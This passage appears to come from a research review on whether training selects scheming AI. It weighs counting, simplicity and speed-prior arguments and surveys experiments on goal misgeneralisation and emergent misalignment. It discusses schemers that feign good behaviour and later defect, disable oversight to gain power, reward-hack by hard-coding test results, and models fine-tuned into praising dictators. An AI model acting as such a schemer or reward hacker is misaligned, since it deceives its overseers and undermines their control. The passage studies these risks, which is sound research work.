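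How much a 50-bit saving matters depends on why training favours simplicity. Fifty spare weights in a trillion would add almost nothing to reward, but the saving could be decisive if training also favours simplicity independently of reward. Under a prior that halves a goal's probability with each additional bit, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as probable. Carlsmith does not assume that training follows such a prior, but his estimate is reassuring only if training does not follow one.

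The real difference may also be far below the maximum. In one of Carlsmith's illustrations, a model stores its concepts in a numbered list, with "pleasure" at position 15 and a subtle idea from Japanese aesthetics at position 125,355. Writing down these positions takes about 4 and 17 bits, which would make pleasure roughly 8,000 times as likely as the aesthetic idea to be the model's goal. But this assumes that concepts that are simple to represent are also simple to point at, and Carlsmith sees no clear reason why they should be.

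### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning implies that neural networks should always overfit, fitting their training data but failing on everything else. Their example is a network that Caballero and co-authors trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible input pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^(430 million) functions map pairs to sums. Only about one in 10⁴²⁶⁷ of these functions fits all 992 training problems, but that still leaves about 10^(430 million), and the share of those that solve even half of the remaining problems is too small for standard software to compute. By the counting argument, the network should fail on new problems, but it generalises.

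Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so an inability to represent them does not explain why training tends to find better ones. Tom Goldstein and co-authors added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks had almost perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new data. They often lay close in weight space to the network that ordinary SGD found, which reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

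Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nothing is known to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If the only two outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's end points uniformly, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint uniformly along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint uniformly from the whole disc.

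The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. This could rescue the argument about scheming if a model's goal explained its behaviour, as it might if a general-purpose planner pursued whatever goal was placed in a replaceable "goal slot". Belrose and Pope reject this picture, which they call goal realism. They expect training to produce many habits that particular contexts activate, and they regard a goal as an observer's summary of behaviour. A separate slot would also be inefficient, because the planner would have to retain knowledge relevant to every goal it might be given.

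In their view, even an explicit internal objective might not function as a goal. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Raising N would produce plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as one in which the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would not produce a plan to hack the classifier or blackmail the hospital.

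However, a reductionist about goals still has to predict behaviour in new situations. Corner-seeking and cheese-seeking mice act differently once the cheese moves, whether or not either has a goal in a deeper sense. Belrose and Pope say that training only has to produce systems that behave well in all the situations they are likely to encounter. But a schemer might become dangerous in a situation that training never included. Carlsmith also replies that people do represent goals explicitly, as when someone books a flight to New York because they want to be there.

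Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. By the same logic, they argue, training should favour networks that overfit, because such a network can compute a constant function outside its training data, which is simpler than generalising. Carlsmith doubts that the parody works, because a function that fits the training data and then switches to a constant is not simple overall.

Belrose and Pope also offer some positive evidence against scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with long chains of strategic reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

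Neither piece of evidence seems strong enough to support that number. A model that writes out its reasoning can spread it over many passes through the network, so the network's limited depth constrains it less. Whether a change in behaviour counts as abrupt depends on how the change is described. Carlsmith points out that a schemer pursues the same goal throughout, even though its actions change.

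### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger answers the overfitting objection by counting programs instead of functions. Suppose a learner has to continue a straight line. Only one function continues it correctly, and countless others fit the given points. But far more programs compute the correct line than compute any particular alternative, because a short program can compute the line, which leaves room for code that has no effect.

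For example, suppose a network can store a program of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A table of memorised answers that takes up half of this leaves 4 million bits free, so there are 2^(4 million) versions of it. A general rule that takes up one kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free and has 2^(7,992,000) versions. Counting programs therefore favours the general rule by a factor of about 2^(4 million). The same mechanism gives simple functions a high probability in randomly initialised networks.

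The reply defeats the parody but does not establish the original argument. Belrose accepts weighting networks by the distribution of their starting weights, but does not consider this a counting argument because it no longer assumes indifference. Hubinger would accept counting over weights but thinks nobody understands weight space well enough to do it. Both therefore accept a weighted sum in principle but disagree about schemers' share of it.

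A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that the answer is "most of it", by treating the counting and simplicity arguments as the same. A specification that reads "the goal is", followed by whatever bits are in memory, is shorter than one that reads "the goal is helpfulness". If the goal slot holds 20 bits and only one of its 2²⁰ possible values means helpfulness, random contents will give some other goal about a million times as often. But this assumes that the model has a goal slot, that training leaves its contents random, and that a model with almost any goal in that slot would scheme well enough to earn full reward.

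Carlsmith defends the hazy version with an analogy. Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without other information, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food, and a uniform prior over restaurants would make the probability 91%. Bob also once played golf, in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. That shows such reasoning sometimes fails, but it is little evidence about his taste in food. In the same way, Carlsmith thinks that someone who knew nothing about deep learning should have given overfitting a substantial probability, and that the absence of overfitting is not by itself evidence against scheming. To make it evidence, one would have to name a property that SGD favours and schemers lack. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but schemers may have that property too.

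Belrose replies that possible goals, unlike the possibilities in cases like Bob's, have no natural unit for counting. A detective with a thousand suspects cares about individual people, so a uniform prior over people is a sensible default, although any evidence about them should replace it.

The same disagreement resurfaced in the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. One commenter argued that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any space unless someone deliberately built in information about them. The post's author replied that very few of the possible sets of DNA that yield something at least as intelligent as a mouse also yield legs, yet evolution produces legs readily because they are useful. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence but would give it less weight the further the count is from how developers actually train models.

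### The odds of scheming in one formula

Bayes' rule puts the two sides' claims into a common form. Suppose a model is capable enough to scheme, and let P(g) be the prior probability of all the weight settings that give such a model the goal g. If every goal under consideration leads to the same behaviour in training, the likelihoods cancel and

odds of scheming = (sum of P(g) over schemer goals) / (sum of P(g) over non-schemer goals)

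The strict counting argument treats every P(g) as equal, which reduces the formula to a ratio of two counts. A simplicity prior instead sets P(g) proportional to 2^(−length of g in bits). Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ schemer goals, or about a trillion, and a single non-schemer goal, the intended one. If each schemer goal takes k more bits to specify than the intended goal, the odds are 2^(40−k):

| Extra bits per schemer goal | Odds of scheming to non-scheming |
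|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁴⁰, about a trillion to 1 for scheming |
| 30 | 2¹⁰, about 1,000 to 1 for scheming |
| 40 | even |
| 50 | 2⁻¹⁰, about 1,000 to 1 against scheming |

The counting argument works only if the number of schemer goals grows faster than each goal's prior probability shrinks. The simplicity argument can succeed with far fewer goals. A single schemer goal that is 10 bits shorter than the intended one has odds of 2¹⁰ to 1 over it, about the same as the trillion goals that are each 30 bits longer have together.

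All these numbers are invented. Researchers do not know how many goals would lead a capable model to scheme, how many bits it takes to encode each goal in a network's weights, or whether the prior halves with each bit. Changing the length difference from 30 to 50 bits changes the result by a factor of about a million, which is enough to reverse it. Neither the existence of a trillion possible goals nor the success of ordinary generalisation determines which row of the table applies.

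The bottom of the fraction is just as uncertain, because a model can fail to have the intended goal without scheming. Carlsmith also considers models that pursue reward within the current episode and models whose goal coincides with the intended one only in training, like that of the corner-seeking mouse. Suppose there are 2²⁰ such goals, each 10 bits longer than the intended one. Together they have 2¹⁰ times the intended goal's prior probability. With the 30-bit schemers from the table, the odds of scheming would fall from about 1,000:1 to roughly 1:1, but the intended goal's posterior probability would still be only about 0.05%.

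The formula also assumes that the model has goals and can scheme. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* lists four properties that deception requires, beginning with goal-directed behaviour. If four such properties were independent and each had a probability of 0.3, all four would hold only 0.8% of the time. But they may not be independent, because training on long and varied tasks could produce several at once.

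### The cost of extra reasoning

Unlike a model that simply pursues the intended goal, a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking whether the time has come to defect. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning may need its own weights, contrary to Hubinger's assumption that only the goals differ in complexity. If it adds 12 bits to every schemer, the example's odds of 2¹⁰ in favour of scheming fall to 2⁻², or 4 to 1 against.

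The reasoning also takes time. A length prior, such as the Solomonoff distribution, ignores how long a program runs. A speed prior penalises running time as well, for example by setting

P(program) ∝ 2^(−length in bits) / running time

Under this formula, a schemer that takes twice as long loses only a factor of two, which a goal one bit shorter would offset. A prior that halves with every extra step of computation would be much harsher, since 50 extra steps would cancel a saving of 50 bits. Whether the speed advantage of honest models outweighs a schemer's shorter goal therefore depends on how steeply the prior penalises time.

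Hubinger thinks that a bias towards simplicity favours schemers and a bias towards speed favours aligned models. But he doubts that developers could rely on a strong speed prior, because it would also make models less capable. Belrose objects to the whole comparison because SGD adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed structure, size and running time, and does not search over programs of different lengths and speeds. Hubinger replies that one can easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size, and that his criticism of the overfitting parody does not depend on Solomonoff's theory.

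Even in a network of fixed size, extra reasoning may reduce reward. Layers that the network uses to plan a later defection are not available for the task, and a model that writes out its thoughts may use some of its limited tokens on strategy. If this raises the loss by 0.001 per example, then over 10,000 independent examples the likelihood of the data under a schemer falls by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That is enough to turn odds of 1,000 to 1 for scheming into about 20 to 1 against. Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of this extra reasoning matters more than any advantage from simpler goals. The disadvantage could be small, though, if a schemer concluded once that it should behave well and then did so out of habit.

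### Whether training can reach a schemer

Because the formula compares finished models, it is reliable only if path dependence is low. Hubinger leans slightly towards thinking it is low, but also considers the case where it is high. A model would then start with rough proxies for its task, such as "go right" in a game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge, while also learning about the world.

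To end up like Jesus in the analogy, the model would have to perfect its proxies before it learned how training works. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for a complex task, because each improvement to a proxy brings less reward than the last and most early progress comes from understanding the world. To end up like Luther, the model would need an accurate pointer to what its developers want. He compares such a pointer to a duckling's rule that the first thing it sees is its mother. The rule is simple but fails if a human raises the duckling, and a model would need many small corrections to remove every such error. Hubinger thinks the easiest change for SGD to make is instead to give the model a long-term goal, since almost any such goal will lead it to use its knowledge of training to perform well. He is less worried about training on pure text prediction, because prediction is a simple goal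 that a model might learn correctly early on.

This story makes different predictions from the simplicity argument. Carlsmith points out that if SGD selected strongly for simple goals and the path did not matter, a schemer should have the simplest long-term goal, even one unrelated to its training. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest, a model trained to collect gold coins would end up with that goal. He finds this implausible and thinks a goal related to gold is more likely. But if prominence in training makes a goal easier to acquire, the intended goal also becomes easier to acquire, since no goal is more prominent.

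Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken the motive for scheming. A schemer performs well partly to keep training from changing its goal. If SGD kept replacing that goal with simpler ones anyway, performing well would not protect it.

One can account for the path training takes by multiplying each P(g) in the formula by how readily training reaches that goal compared with a random draw from the prior. If training reached schemers 4,000 times less readily than their prior probability suggests, odds of 2¹⁰ to 1 in favour of scheming would become about 4 to 1 against. If Hubinger is right about the easiest path, the correction would instead raise the odds of scheming. Nobody has measured this correction for goals either.

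### Behavioural selection and later accounts

More recent proposals put less emphasis on the number of possible goals and more on what training rewards. Mallen's behavioural selection model applies to cognitive patterns, the parts of a model's internal computation that drive its actions. Mallen, in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, asks which patterns lead to actions in training that cause those same patterns to have influence once the model is deployed. The follow-up describes three kinds of pattern that can all succeed by this standard:

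| Pattern | What it pursues | Expected behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake | finds creative ways to obtain reward when they become available |
| Schemer | an almost arbitrary long-term goal, with influence as a means | tries to gain power, for example by disabling oversight |
| Kludge | a collection of proxies that fit the training tasks | is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently |

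If each pattern is optimal for selection, they all produce the same behaviour in training, including reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). A coding model that writes the expected test results into its program could be doing so because of any of these patterns. If the cause is a general drive for reward, Mallen expects a more powerful version of the model to seek reward by manipulation or by taking control, but he doesn't expect this if the cause is a kludge.

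Selection does not favour any of these patterns over the others, as with equally fit types under the replicator equation, so the model needs a prior to determine how common each should be. Mallen also acknowledges that the model omits what happens when an AI reflects on its own goals, which he says might be the main influence on them. He expects AI systems' motivations to keep changing in deployment as the systems gain better memory and communicate more, much as culture has shaped human motives since our ancestors evolved.

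Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026) suggests a different source for the prior. To predict human writing well, a language model has to learn to write dialogue for many people and fictional characters. Anthropic describes the assistant that users talk to as one of these characters. If this is right, the relevant prior is over characters rather than arbitrary goals. A character who wants to fill the universe with hydrogen should be improbable, because such characters are rare in human writing. Characters who feign loyalty to gain power are much more common, so scheming would remain possible. Its probability would depend on the training text and on which characters fit the behaviour the assistant is rewarded for.

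Sceptics have also shifted towards arguing from observed behaviour. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current models' friendliness is little evidence of their true motives. The paper argues that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. The strength of this evidence depends on how patient a schemer would be. If a schemer would give itself away in one conversation in a thousand, 10,000 conversations with no sign of scheming would divide the odds of scheming by about 22,000. The same conversations would leave the odds unchanged if it would wait until it was confident of success.

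## Which goals training selects in experiments

Nobody has measured the prior probabilities in the dispute about scheming, but researchers can observe which simpler goals training produces. They train an agent in situations where two goals earn the same reward, then test it where the goals call for different actions. In agents trained from scratch, the result depends on the architecture, the training algorithm and the choice of training situations. In agents built on language models, it also depends on what the model learned about human behaviour before reward-based training began.

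### Coins, corners and colours

The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco and co-authors trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

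An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it, so the success rate alone doesn't show how often an agent pursues the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent reached the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin could be anywhere, while a baseline agent reached it in 55.50%. The standard agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate is compatible with not pursuing the coin at all.

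The agent's behaviour in ordinary levels also doesn't show which goal replaced the coin, because "move right" and "go to the end wall" lead to the same behaviour there. Langosco and co-authors therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and the agent kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But their training algorithm, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and so guides changes to the policy. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The same data and reward had produced different proxies in the policy and the critic, and Langosco and co-authors conclude that the two have different inductive biases.

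Another of their experiments seemed to show a bias towards colour over shape. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They noticed that when the original software shrank each image for the agent, lines became invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time.

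They built a simpler maze without this flaw, trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, and tested each agent on 1,000 levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The way computers encode colour explains this result. Yellow on a screen is red and green with no blue, and the agent receives each of these colours as a separate grid of numbers, so it can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect a green line or a yellow gem but not a red line. On black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. This preference accounted for 56% of the variance in their choices between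 the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent general bias towards colour was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of grid, which varied with the seed.

Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. If that rate is typical, a developer who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing such an agent. The seed determined both the starting weights and the training mazes, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also cannot test the volume hypothesis, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not estimate how much of weight space each preference fills.

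### How much evidence outweighs the bias

Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the network and the policy update method fixed and varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour. One environment was the maze with cheese usually in the corner, and another had cheese usually on a dish. In a third, the agent needed keys to open chests, and most training levels had few keys and many chests. An agent that has learned to collect keys for their own sake keeps collecting them even when it has more than it needs.

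They measured average reward on distinguishing levels, not how many agents pursued each goal. When they drew training levels at random from a fixed distribution, agents in the corner and key environments kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, 1% was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and co-authors found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly improved generalisation.

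When 1% of mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward, and training did not correct this loss. The same network and algorithm needed only a tenth as many distinguishing mazes for the dish, so the strength of the bias depends on the pair of goals. This is possibly because the network must detect both the dish and the cheese, while the corner is always in the same place.

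Agents can sometimes learn the intended goal from training data that does not cover every situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and co-authors trained CoinRun agents with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and these agents went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The training data ruled out the goal "go to the end" but still fitted "collect coins near the right-hand end", so the inductive bias favoured the intended goal. Collecting coins everywhere was apparently easier to learn than collecting them in one region. The bias was less helpful in a maze where Langosco and co-authors varied the position of the cheese within a region around the corner. That agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

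A developer can also let an adversary choose the training levels, picking those where the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the agent gets more of the evidence it needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its reward in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets.

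In the corner maze, all the adversarial methods prevented misgeneralisation even when distinguishing levels made up only 1% of the underlying distribution. The strongest method edited levels and was given the highest achievable reward in each. It was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But when it had to estimate the highest reward from past attempts, it did worse than random sampling in the key environment, because agents rarely scored well on distinguishing levels by chance. Since the adversary works by changing the data, its success is evidence that data can overcome the bias, but doesn't show how strong the bias is without such data.

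### Stages of learning in a gridworld

An agent's apparent goal can also change within a single training run. Elliott and colleagues analysed this using the generalised posterior over policies described earlier and their free energy formula for it, in which regret replaces the loss. Their proof of the formula requires that no episode can yield more reward than the best expected reward from its starting point. A maze without chance events meets this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy. Games of chance generally don't, because a lucky episode can exceed the best expected reward.

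According to the formula, the posterior should move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret as the number of recorded runs, n, grows. To test whether ordinary training does the same, Elliott and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in an empty room of 11 × 11 cells. The mouse earned γ^(T−1) for reaching the cheese after T steps, with the discount rate γ slightly below 1 so that shorter routes earned more. In the main setting, γ was 0.98, and the cheese was placed in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes on average and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse's network had 15 convolutional layers and was trained with REINFORCE.

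The policy stayed nearly constant for long periods and then changed quickly. The local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure of complexity in the free energy formula, rose at each change. Elliott and colleagues estimated it for 25 independently trained models:

| Stage | Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.42 | 5.65 |
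| 2 | take a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126.17 | 47.04 |
| 3 | take a shortest path towards the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 |

During the final stage, the LLC estimate slowly fell while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to SGD reaching simpler representations of the same policy.

Changing the data or the reward altered the sequence of stages. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents for each of twelve combinations of γ and the share of episodes with random placement. Arriving 20 steps late reduces the reward by 46% when γ is 0.97 but by only 18% when it is 0.99, so the first policy's wasted moves reduce the reward less when γ is higher. Agents trained with a higher γ took longer to reach the second stage. At γ = 0.99, with random placement in 60% or 70% of episodes, they skipped that stage and went straight to seeking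 the cheese. Elliott and colleagues chose the main setting because it gave the largest share of runs with both transitions, so the three stages are less regular in the other settings.

They also rearrange the free energy formula into a condition for the posterior to favour a simpler policy with higher regret:

difference in LLC > (n / log n) × difference in regret

If developers consider a policy safe only when its regret is low enough, the favoured policy may be misaligned. The estimates for the second and third stages differ by about 203. Taken at face value, and without the formula's smaller terms, they imply that the posterior would favour the corner-seeking policy for up to about 250,000 runs if its regret were 0.01 higher, and for up to about 20,000 if it were 0.1 higher.

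A mouse that earns less than the full reward may therefore be following a different, simpler policy rather than an unfinished version of the intended one. Elliott and colleagues suggest that agents could learn to acquire resources for a similar reason. An agent trained in many environments could learn a separate strategy for each, but a general habit of gaining resources or control might be simpler to represent, so the posterior could favour it despite its higher regret. The gridworld does not test this suggestion.

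Elliott and colleagues describe the precise relationship between the posterior and SGD as an open problem. To estimate the LLC, they sampled the posterior only near trained weights, and they did not check which policy it favours at each n. Deep linear networks show similar steps without Bayesian selection. The experiment supports the predicted order of the stages but doesn't establish why training follows it.

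### The pretrained model as a prior

Developers usually make a language-model agent by giving further training to a base model that has learned to predict text. Before any reward arrives, the base model already assigns a probability to every possible output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that a common form of reinforcement learning treats these probabilities as a prior. It maximises

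J(π) = E[r(x)] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the trained model, π₀ the base model, r(x) the reward for output x, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. The expectation is over outputs of π. To find the best π, define

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z

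When one substitutes this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = −β × KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the best possible model. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through. In an environment with chance events, though, the formula would also make lucky events more probable, which no policy can do, so the agent can only approximate π*.

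Suppose one behaviour earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Its probability after training depends on β and on its probability in the base model:

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Starting from 0.01 | Starting from 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 69% |

Behaviours with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the base model. If an honest solution starts at 0.9% and a cheating one at 0.1%, and both earn the same reward, they end at 54% and 6% when β is 0.2. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the KL penalty, the objective does not preserve such ratios, and a single output with the highest reward would receive all of the probability.

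These percentages describe the outputs of one model, so they do not mean that 54% of training runs would produce an honest model. The prior is also over outputs, not the goals behind them. If a helpful character and a scheming one would give exactly the same answer, the formula assigns a probability to that answer but doesn't determine which character the model has learned.

Actual training may also stop far from π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward in such training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

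### Staying close to the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the base model even without a penalty for moving away from it. They prove that, under idealised conditions with rewards of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, KL(π‖π₀), among the policies that always succeed and that the model can represent.

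In the earlier example of a model that gave two correct answers with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the perfect policy closest to the base model gives them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its divergence is 0.69. A policy that always gives the less common answer is equally successful, but its divergence is 2.3.

The proof assumes that training alternates between exactly reweighting the model's outputs and refitting the model to the reweighted outputs. A plain policy gradient instead shifts probability towards the more common answer, so real training may favour nearby solutions without finding the nearest one.

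Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty. When the two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

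Two differences between the methods could explain this. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, and GRPO also makes wrong answers less probable. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by testing all four combinations on the science questions. Models trained on their own outputs stayed closer to the base model and forgot less, whether or not the training penalised wrong answers.

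They then trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many output distributions were equally accurate. The KL divergence from the base model predicted how much the network forgot about an earlier clothing task, with an R² of 0.96. In the language models, R² was 0.71. The best predictor was KL(π₀‖π). The theorem concerns KL(π‖π₀), which did almost as well on the digit task, with an R² of 0.93.

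In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's results. The preference for nearby solutions therefore comes from the data the model generates for itself, and a developer can reproduce it with a different training objective.

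In the earlier comparison with evolution strategies, GRPO left about 95% of the weights practically unchanged. Rounding may explain part of that result. Shenfeld and colleagues also saw sparse updates in their experiments and traced them to bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which small changes to a weight are lost to rounding. When they used 32-bit numbers instead, performance was the same but the updates were no longer sparse.

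When an agent trains on its own outputs, the base model limits which goals reward can reinforce. If the base model produces a behaviour once in a billion answers, the behaviour has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million samples, and rewarding it has no effect until it appears. Similarly, selection in a population cannot favour a rare mutant until it appears. Training can still reach such a behaviour if intermediate steps also earn reward. Shenfeld and colleagues tested models of at most seven billion weights, and do not know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

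### Narrow training with broad effects

Supervised fine-tuning allows another test of which solution training selects. In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training data also fit a narrower solution, in which the model writes insecure code but otherwise behaves as before.

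In a control experiment, Betley and co-authors presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone therefore cannot explain the effect. A Bayesian account can explain the difference, because a helpful person might write such code for a course but would rarely do so unasked.

Suppose the base model gives a malicious character prior odds of 1 to 1,000 relative to a helpful one, and the malicious character is 50 times as likely to insert a flaw unasked. One training example with an unrequested flaw raises the malicious character's odds to 1 to 20, and a second raises them to 2.5 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code and both characters would comply, the odds stay at 1 to 1,000.

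The remaining candidate is the narrow solution, a helpful character with an exception for code. Suppose its prior probability is 1,000 times lower than the malicious character's. Over 6,000 examples, a loss just 0.0012 lower per example would make up for that. In a Bayesian account, the broad solution, the malicious character, can therefore be more probable only if it fits the data almost as well as the narrow one.

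Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule on a fixed fine-tuning task to look for a better-aligned alternative. They found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. A narrow solution might still exist in a region that none of their schedules reached. According to a summary in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Soligo and co-authors showed that the broad solution is easier for the model. A solution could be easier to find because it fills more of weight space or because it requires changing the weights less.

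Gradients provide some evidence about how training reaches the broad solution. If a step that teaches insecure code also makes malicious answers more probable, gradient descent may move towards general malice regardless of how much volume that solution fills. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests this by comparing the gradients of insecure-code examples and matched secure ones with those of broadly misaligned answers. In 60.4% of random pairings in a Qwen model and 86.5% in a Mistral model, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to those of the misaligned answers than the secure example's was, where chance would give 50%. These gradients were measured after fine-tuning and may have been different at its start. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that even the first gradient step is linked to broad misalignment.

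Emergent misalignment does not depend on code or on supervised training. Turner, Taylor and others reproduced it with data ranging from bad medical advice to reward hacks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in GPT-4o after training on bad advice in several domains, but not after training on good advice in the same domains. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice also produced it. Further training on only 200 benign samples removed the misalignment from a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Minder and co-authors argue that fine-tuning on narrow datasets like these is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that experimenters should mix in benign data.

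### Personas learned in pretraining

These results fit Anthropic's persona selection model, in which training selects a character that the base model has already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests whether such a character exists before fine-tuning. Harmful data from four unrelated domains affected the same small set of directions in the model's internal activations, and these directions were already present in the original model. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing them from the weight gradients left it at 26.6%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%.

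The same experimenters found that spreading a fixed number of harmful examples over more domains increased broad misalignment. A prior that favours short descriptions would predict this, because each new domain adds an exception to the description of the narrow solution, while the description of the malicious character stays the same.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment from earlier training. Erosion alone would not explain why adding the shared directions to an otherwise unchanged model makes it misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports broad misalignment in "helpful-only" models, which have not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests and so have less alignment to lose. Both processes may still contribute in ordinary models.

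Pretraining may also influence where the misalignment appears. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations each test question produced before the narrow fine-tuning and could predict from them how aligned the answers would be afterwards. Harmless data can also shift a model's character. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites a finding by Betley and co-authors that training on outdated bird taxonomy can do this, presumably because such text is typical of a different kind of writer.

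The order of fine-tuning also matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas for particular contexts. Changes to the default persona should then spread more widely than changes to a local one. In experiments with 120 fine-tuned models, they found that earlier fine-tuning in the default context could make the effects of later training in another context spread further.

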